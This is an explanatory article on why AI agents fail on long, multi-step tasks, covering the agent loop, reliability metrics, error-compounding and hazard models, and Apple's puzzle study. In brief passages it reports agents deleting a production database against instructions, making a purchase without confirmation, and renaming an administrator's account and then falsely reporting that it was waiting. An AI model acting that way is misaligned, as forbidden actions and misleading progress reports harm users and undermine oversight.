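# Why general-purpose AI models can be brittle on rare, multi-step agent tasks

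## How a general-purpose model works as an agent

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can use them for many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing code. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies build the same model into chat windows, search pages, programming tools and office software. Many also run it as an agent, which is a language model in a loop that chooses an action, receives the result and repeats these steps until it stops.

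Agents can score well on tests and still fail in real use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that average success is not enough to judge an agent by, and that reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, needs its own measurements. Some explanations for the gap between test scores and real use involve the model, and others involve the software around it.

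### From predicting text to calling tools

Developers start with pre-training, in which they feed a neural network (layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections) billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives developers a good reason to sell the same weights many times.

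Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it further on worked examples of the behaviour they want, and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check where one exists, as for maths or code. According to the same review, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Post-training probably matters even more for agents than for chat, because very little text on the internet shows anyone doing tasks such as operating a particular shop's refund system.

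Post-training also teaches many current models to write intermediate text, called thinking, before they answer or act. The review illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without thinking answered "sugar cube" and invented a justification for each line, while one with thinking checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and correctly chose the coffee bean.

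To use a database, a model needs tool calls, which are structured text that the surrounding software must parse to run a named function with given arguments. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, trace the practice to two 2023 papers. Toolformer showed that a model could learn, largely without human labels, when and how to call a calculator or a search engine. ReAct had the model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result, and most agents still follow that pattern.

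### The loop

The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompt, the tools, any memory and the rules for stopping. The harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex is unusually well documented. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it part by part.

Suppose a programmer wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt: a system message, the list of available tools, model-specific instructions, a note on which folders the agent may change, and finally the programmer's request. The model replies with some thinking and a tool call to print the current README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the updated prompt back to the model. The model can now read the file's text and call a tool to edit it. This loop repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message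 to the user instead of a tool call.

Codex resends the full history with every request, so the model's only information about its earlier steps is the record in the prompt, including any mistakes. The model's own output normally ends the loop, so a message that the job is done stops the run even if the job is unfinished. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore separates the transcript, the record of everything in the run, from the outcome, the final state of the world. If a booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

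The prompt can't grow forever, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at one time, including its own outputs. This limit is called the context window. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 list a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. The documents of a simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of agents that have to look up company policy, take up about 195,000 tokens, or roughly a fifth of that. Long runs can still fill the window, since an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items so that the run can continue.

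### A refund in twelve steps

The loop also applies to less technical work, such as customer service. In an invented example, a customer of an online shop wants to return all three items of an order. The list price was $120, and she paid $100 by credit card after a $20 coupon. She wants the refund on a gift card she already has with the shop, and she wants the coupon back, although it has since expired.

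Most of the rules come from the retail policy that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote for a simulated shop. The agent must establish the customer's identity even if she offers her account number. It must check that the order has arrived, and it must list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. A refund may go only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, and each order allows one return. The coupon is an addition. A run might go like this:

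1. The agent asks for the customer's email address.
2. It finds the account that belongs to the address.
3. It reads her profile and finds the gift card there.
4. It reads the order, which has the status "delivered" and contains three items.
5. It asks whether all three are to go back, since there will be no second return.
6. It reads the payment record: $120, less $20, leaves $100 on the credit card.
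7. It looks up the coupon and finds the expiry date.
8. It searches the shop's policy for a rule on expired coupons.
9. It works out what she is owed: $100 and, under this shop's rule, no new coupon.
10. It sets out the items, the amount and the gift card, and waits for her yes.
11. It calls the return tool with the order number, three item numbers and the gift card's number.
12. It reads the order again, checks the change and tells her the result.

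Each of these is a step, meaning one action or one update of the task's state. None of the steps is hard, but they depend on one another. If the agent mistakes the list price for the amount paid at step 6, it can do every later step correctly and still promise the customer $20 too much. Yao and colleagues found a real failure of this sort in 2024, when a customer asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to exchange two items from one order. The policy allowed only one exchange call, and the agent used it for the first item alone, so it could not exchange the second.

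Even a careful test can miss some errors. *τ-bench* scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the customer received the information she needed. An agent that skipped step 10 and issued the right refund without her confirmation would pass, as Yao and colleagues point out.

The refund is a fairly short task for an agent. Task length is usually described in terms of an agent's horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Some researchers measure this in steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it in the time a skilled person would need, and its best-known figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. A task can be short in time but long in steps, since a job that a clerk finishes in minutes may take an agent a dozen dependent steps.

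The refund is also rare. Returns, gift cards and expired coupons are each common, but the three together may come up only a few times a month. Requests like this form the long tail, the many kinds of task that are each rare but together make up a real share of use. If a thousand kinds of request each account for 0.03 per cent of a shop's traffic, they add up to 30 per cent of it, but hardly anyone would write a test for any one of them.

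### One model, many products

The shop would probably rent a model for its refund agent rather than train one, and its staff might use the same model to draft emails. The weights would be the same in both uses, but nearly everything else can differ.

The most visible difference is the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of every conversation. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic's *System prompts* page notes that updates to it do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies use to build on the model. A shop that builds its agent through the API has to write its own instructions, and their content can matter a great deal. When Yao and colleagues removed only the policy document from the prompt of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, its success rate in the simulated shop fell only from 61.2 to 56.8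 per cent, presumably because common sense covers most retail rules. In a simulated airline, with stranger rules about baggage and cancellations, it fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent. Newer models are also sensitive to what their prompts contain. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback after deployment, reports that published frontier results on the simulated bank are around 25 per cent when the agent has to find the right documents itself. With those documents placed directly in the prompt, the best models reach about 40 per cent.

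Agents also differ in their tools. Codex gives its model a command line, a planning tool, web search and any tools the user adds. The agent in Yao and colleagues' shop has fifteen functions for tasks such as looking up or cancelling an order, and no command line.

Each product also needs a default for reasoning effort, the setting that governs how much thinking the model does. Higher effort does not reliably improve accuracy. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran OpenAI's o4-mini through the airline test in one harness, where it scored 22 per cent on low effort and 18 per cent on high. With 50 tasks, that is eleven successes against nine, too close to rank the two settings. Claude Opus 4 scored 44 per cent both with and without high effort. Albayaydh and colleagues cite the leaderboard's broader finding that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. These models date from 2025, but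 the setting is still in use. *Learning on the Job* ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort, while Fable 5.2 always has thinking on and adapts the amount.

A product may also contain more than one model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes. Such a product needs routing, a rule that decides which model handles each request, so two customers who ask the same question may get answers from different models.

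It is hard to judge how good a model is when it acts as an agent because, as Anthropic states, a test of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

### Two senses of load

A complaint that a model breaks down under sustained load may refer to a long task or to a busy server, which are unrelated problems. In a long task, the history grows with each step and fills the context window. By step 90, a fact the model needs may be a hundred thousand tokens back, or may have been lost when the history was compacted. This load comes from the run itself, so it occurs even on an idle server.

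Heavy traffic can also make an agent fail. When many people use a service at once, requests slow down, time out or return errors, and a two-step task can fail as easily as a long one. This may happen on the model's servers or on a tool's, such as the shop's order database. Rabanser and colleagues simulate some of these failures by injecting timeouts and error responses into an agent's tools, then measure how much of its normal accuracy it keeps. An agent should retry or find another way when a tool fails, but a fragile one gives up or perhaps issues the refund twice.

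Because the harness resends the history at each step, the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt is 200,000 tokens long, and the model has by then received about ten million tokens in total. Bolin describes how caching, which reuses earlier computation as long as the start of the prompt stays identical, makes the computation needed to run the model grow roughly linearly instead. Long runs still use a lot of computation. But a report that an agent failed "under load" is hard to use unless it specifies whether the agent lost track of its task at step 90, for example, or its database call timed out, because these failures need different repairs.

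### Counting successes

The simplest score for an agent is pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt. The pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep whichever version works. The pass^k score, which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer service, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt independently has a 75 per cent chance of success, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent.

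An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on each task. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same expected average as one with a 50% chance of success on every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks always succeed, half always fail | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every task is a coin flip | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

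A shop could use the first agent once it knew which half of the tasks to keep away from it. The second agent can do every task, but the shop can't rely on it for any of them.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for the task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and the score is the average over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, the pass^2 estimate is 28/45, or about 62 per cent. For pass@k, the formula is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

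Real agents fall between the two in the table. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of the retail tasks in 2024, and its pass^8 was just under 25 per cent. If the chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent, so the agent must have nearly always succeeded on some tasks and rarely on others. Agents have improved since then. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a later test in the same family, reports a pass rate of 82.2 per cent for reference agents written by experts, on tasks that cover telecoms and banking as well as retail and airlines.

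pass^k has a limit that matters for rare tasks. The k attempts are all at the same task, with the same customer and the same database, and only the wording of the conversation varies. Eight clean runs of the refund above would be good evidence about that refund, but they would tell the shop very little about the next odd request to come in.

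## The view that small errors multiply

A mistake at any step can spoil the twelve-step refund. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes the refund about 89 per cent of the time, because 0.99¹² is 0.886. With 95 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds only 54 per cent of the time. One view is that this compounding of errors explains most of the brittleness of agents. On this view, a model can be very good at each step and still fail on long tasks, and a benchmark made of short tasks won't show the problem.

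### From LeCun's slide to a horizon formula

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University and at the time also at Meta, made the argument famous in 2023 with slides for a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. He repeated it in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). In his argument, all possible sequences of tokens form a tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree, and LeCun assumes that an answer that leaves it cannot return. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he accepted that training can reduce e but denied that it can remove the problem. He was still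 calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

For an agent, the natural unit is the step rather than the token. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the corresponding horizon. They assume that the model gets each step right with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. To find the horizon at success rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

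n = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

As the last column shows, an agent that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right can take only about ten steps before its chance of making no errors drops below 99 per cent.

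But the same formula also supports the optimists' case. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes every horizon about ten times longer. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent, which would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Developers may also raise the effective p without changing the model, for example by having several copies vote on each step.

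The formula alone doesn't show whether language models are doomed, because the result depends on the size of e, which LeCun's slide doesn't estimate. If an agent completes half of its runs at 100,000 tokens each, and no error can be repaired, then its error rate can be at most about seven per million tokens. Either models make fatal errors very rarely or they repair many of their errors. In both cases the token-level argument is much weaker, though the step-level one may still hold.

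### Ord's half-life and its retraction

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied the idea to METR's results for real agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which is its chance of failing in the next minute of the task given no failure so far. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life would be the 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

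If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, 0.25, close enough to the prediction given the noise. The exponential curve also fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

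People fit the pattern less well. Their success rate was about 50 per cent on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put it near 6 per cent at twelve hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

In February 2026 he withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. The chance of surviving to time t is

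S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's original exponential. If k is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1 it rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but k hardly changed from one generation to the next.

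This matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. Solving the Weibull formula for the time at which success falls to s gives t = λ(−ln s)^(1/k). When we divide the 99% horizon by the 50% horizon, λ cancels and leaves

(ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/k) = (1/69)^(1/k).

With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. With a falling hazard of k = 0.6, it is about 1/1,160. For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, because more of the failures come early.

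Unfortunately the Weibull curve isn't the only candidate. METR uses a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Ord reports that it fits slightly better than the Weibull, though he finds the Weibull more plausible in advance. With β = 0.8, the value that Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses for illustration, the 99% horizon is about 1/312 of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three curves give:

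| Curve | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 minutes | 0.1% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 1.9 minutes | 14% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 31 seconds | 6% |

All three curves agree at ten hours, but the longest task the agent can do with 99 per cent reliability could be nine minutes or half a minute, depending on the curve. The gap between the two newer curves is even wider in Ord's own comparison, where the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. He concludes that 99 per cent horizons are very uncertain, and that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

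In the web edition of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord also claims that dividing the hazard by some factor at every moment multiplies every horizon by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true of a constant hazard but not of the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, where halving the hazard makes every horizon about 3.2 times as long and cutting it by only about a third doubles them.

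It is unclear how far this extends beyond METR's tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the time humans need for a task predicts a model's success too weakly, because a time horizon would then mean little.

### How the hazard can fall and rise at once

Hamilton's result may show only that tasks differ in difficulty, not that an agent gets safer as it works.

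Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that the agent's chance of failing at the next step doubles by step 50 on both kinds, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent on easy tasks and from 5 to 10 per cent on hard ones. At 50 steps the agent still completes about 93 per cent of the easy tasks but only 2 per cent of the hard ones, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Someone who plotted average success against length without knowing which tasks were which would infer that the failure rate per step had fallen from about 2.6 per cent at the start to 0.4 per cent at step 50, even though it had doubled on both kinds of task.

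Ord raised a version of this worry in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves the general point. If β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazards can produce a log-logistic curve exactly. Tasks with rising hazards can also produce the same curve. More data of this kind would not distinguish these explanations, because the curve contains only one average for each task length, and the answer depends on how success varies between tasks of the same length.

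Repeated runs of the same task can indicate whether an agent's hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The agent's pass^2 score at one hour, which is its chance of succeeding in both of two runs, should then equal its ordinary success rate at two hours. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and pass^2 at one hour will match ordinary success at some length shorter than two hours. In METR's newer data, the median model's pass^2 at one hour matched its ordinary success at roughly 95 minutes, which suggests a rising hazard.

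The evidence for a rising hazard is suggestive at best. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 from 2025, the 95 per cent intervals from runs in separate batches all lay on the side of a rising hazard. In the newer release, this was true of three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way. The result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. No model's interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard.

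Zhao's method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, only longer. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the same pattern would appear even in an agent that didn't change during a run. To tell whether the pattern comes from changes in the agent or from harder tasks, researchers need to give agents the same kind of task at several controlled lengths.

### Experiments that vary the length

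In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models over 10,664 recorded runs. Three of the four task families give the model a series of operations to work through: updating account balances, following a variable through a list of assignments, or editing a short string. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent uses tool calls to follow a hidden chain and can't see the next link until it has inspected the current one. A program checks every answer, so no judge's opinion affects the score.

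Mittal tested whether success falls geometrically (the pⁿ formula), in a straight line, or at a threshold after holding steady. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This is decent evidence that errors multiply, but fitting better than two alternatives doesn't show that p is constant, and some of Mittal's other results suggest that it isn't. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step fell over a run, partly because of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones.

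The ToolQA results are further from the formula. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, succeeded every time at two and four links, 87 per cent of the time at eight and 13 per cent at sixteen. If p were constant, the success rate at sixteen links would be the square of the rate at eight, or about 76 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67 per cent at eight links to zero at sixteen, where the formula gives 45. The samples look small, since all the published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, and one model did better at sixteen links than at four. Even so, a drop from 87 to 13 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

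Mittal also tested whether the number of steps or the length of the text causes the decline. Some runs kept the full history, while others kept only the current state and a short window of recent turns. The shorter prompts made the decline steeper, though they should have helped if long text were the cause. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about half, compared with 36 per cent when the model kept its full history. With all the operations in a single prompt, the odds fell at about the same rate as with the full history, but from a lower starting point. These results are good evidence against the idea that crude truncation fixes the problem, but weaker evidence that long text is harmless, because the shortened prompts also removed the model's record of its own working.

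The study's projections for real benchmarks don't follow from its own numbers. Mittal says the projections apply the geometric law with an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, and reports expected success rates of 0.42 on eight-step tasks and 0.24 on hundred-step tasks. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. No single per-step accuracy fits both projections, since the first requires about 0.90 and the second about 0.986. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could produce a decline that slow, but Mittal doesn't describe doing this, so the projections are best ignored.

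The models are also mostly old. They include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about one billion weights, and the newest commercial one is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 2025. METR's newer data contain ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, compared with 59 minutes for the best model in Ord's first essay. The results show that a model can look perfect at four steps and be nearly useless at sixteen, but current leading agents probably don't collapse that early.

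A test called HORIZON covers more realistic work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* to test GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, on web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, so a purchase that required eight actions still counted as eight if an agent wasted forty moves on it. They then lengthened the tasks in stages by inserting necessary subtasks or joining several tasks together.

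As tasks got longer, success usually stayed steady or declined slowly before dropping sharply, but the drop came at a different point in each domain. Success on web tasks collapsed after very little extension, while operating-system and database tasks could be extended further before it fell. Robot tasks became much harder with even a small extension. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that reliably moves a single coloured cube fails completely when it has to make three moves in a row. The paper concludes that no single breaking point applies to every domain.

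The simplest version of the argument doesn't explain a plateau followed by a sharp drop, because the curve pⁿ falls fastest at the start. That pattern suggests that the later steps are harder, or that the agent gets worse at them. Some of the sharpness may come from how the stages were built, because one stage can add several actions and also complicate the plan. Even so, a company that measured p on its database agent would learn little about how far the same model could get on the web.

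### Independence and recovery

The pⁿ formula also assumes that errors are independent, and in practice they often aren't. In one of HORIZON's database examples, an agent builds a table early on and forgets to exclude deleted records, so every later analysis that uses the table comes out wrong. Counting the wrong steps would give many errors, although the agent made only one.

When errors cluster like this, long tasks are easier than the average error rate suggests. If errors occur independently at 1 per cent of steps, 37 per cent of hundred-step runs contain no errors. If the same number of errors always came ten in a row, about 90 per cent of runs would finish without an error.

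Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a related objection to LeCun's token-level version. They argue that only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context, while the rest are nearly always right. Reliability then depends on the number of key tokens, and if that number levels off as a text gets longer, so does the risk of error. They cite a finding that about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text are key, but this doesn't show that the number levels off. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. They hypothesise that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than length, but acknowledge that they have not fitted this to data.

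Recovery could change the result much more. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 10 per cent chance per step of returning, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91 per cent (0.10/(0.10 + 0.01)). Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 500 steps is below 1 per cent. Miranda suggests testing which model fits systems that can check their own work, for example with a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no results yet.

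The available evidence suggests that agents often fail to recover from errors even when they have the information to do so. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the fault.

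We can't estimate from these figures how often agents recover in general, because the sample contains only failures. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded, and so been left out. The study does show that agents could have avoided many of the failures by using information already in the transcript.

Albayaydh and colleagues suggest that poor recovery makes long runs fail faster than a constant hazard would predict, but that doesn't follow. If an agent never recovers but its chance of a new error stays the same, its chance of success is exactly pⁿ, as a constant hazard predicts. Success declines faster only if the error rate rises during the run, as it does in Mittal's data.

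If recovery can be improved, the gain could be large. An agent that makes an error at 1 per cent of steps but immediately repairs nine out of ten has a 50% horizon of 693 steps instead of 69, the same as an agent that errs at 0.1 per cent of steps. But the gain is limited to errors the agent can undo. The paper on failed runs describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Working from an administrator's account, it renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

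## The view that reasoning fails beyond some complexity

On the compounding view, a long task is a chain of short ones, and a model that makes fewer mistakes gets further. A stronger claim is that on some deep or recursive tasks, models stop following any sound method past a certain complexity, so neither a lower error rate nor more time to think would help. Supporters call this a collapse of reasoning. If they are right, an agent could fail near the start of a complex task even though it makes almost no mistakes on simpler ones.

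### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known evidence comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could make harder one notch at a time without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
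- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones, using one empty space and never moving backwards.
- **River Crossing:** take several actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

Tower of Hanoi has a recursive solution, meaning one that uses itself on a smaller version of the problem. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

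M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. Eight disks take 255 moves and twelve take 4,095, although the rules stay the same and each move is easy.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without thinking, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, all released by early 2025. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each level of difficulty. A simulator checked every move, and an answer with any illegal move counted as a failure.

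On easy puzzles, the models without thinking matched or beat those with it and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking. The amount of thinking grew with difficulty until accuracy was close to collapse, then shrank, although the models still had plenty of tokens left. This decline was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini.

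Supplying the algorithm didn't help either. With the recursive Hanoi procedure in the prompt, a model only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. (Sinha and colleagues also tested execution separately from planning.) Shojaee and colleagues report the same result for Checker Jumping, but that test is weaker because the algorithm they supplied is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

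The failures on River Crossing are the hardest to explain by length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk Hanoi almost every time, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It typically made its first illegal move around move four. In one published example with two pairs, the model rejected several legal positions because it overlooked that an actor's own agent was present. It then accepted a crossing that left an actor with a rival agent, and declared the solution correct.

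Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be scarce on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the limit depends partly on how familiar a problem is, as well as how complex it is.

### Which objections hold

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came from the design of the tests. One objection is that some answers would have exceeded the models' token limit. Lawsen estimates that a Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the answer for thirteen disks would need about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Even twelve may be too many, because the prompt also told models to write out the complete list of moves while thinking, and two copies of that list would take about 82,000 tokens.

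But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the answer needs at most about 2,600 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest that went up to eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens, a limit judged sufficient from the output lengths in the Apple study. Lawsen says that models may choose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That could explain some unfinished lists and perhaps some of the decrease in thinking length. It doesn't explain illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50 at eight disks.

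Lawsen is clearly right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat that holds k people can take any number of pairs across if k is at least four, but at most 2k − 1 pairs if k is smaller. The Apple tests used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, and marked models wrong for not solving these impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have also dropped those cases. The collapse at three pairs remains, since a two-person boat can carry three pairs across.

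He also objects that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find, while the simulator accepted any correct one. The prompt printed in the revised Apple study no longer asks for the shortest.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

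| Puzzle | Where accuracy collapses | Do output limits explain it? | Impossible cases | Success with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7–8 disks (127–255 moves) | Only from about 12 disks | None | Yes, at 15 disks |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs (11 moves) | No | 6 pairs or more | No test |
| Checker Jumping | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) | No | None | No test |
| Blocks World | By 30 blocks | No | None | No test |

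Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They also question whether a model that can't follow a procedure can be trusted to write complex code. The first point is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a textbook exercise in recursion. But a company deploying an agent cares whether the task gets done, and an agent with a command line can run the program.

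### Can small slips make a cliff?

The shape of the Hanoi curve is poor evidence of a collapse, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets 99.9 per cent of moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would solve 97 per cent of puzzles with five disks, 77 per cent with eight, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve. A graph of these results against the number of disks shows a steep drop, even though the chance of an error on each move stays the same.

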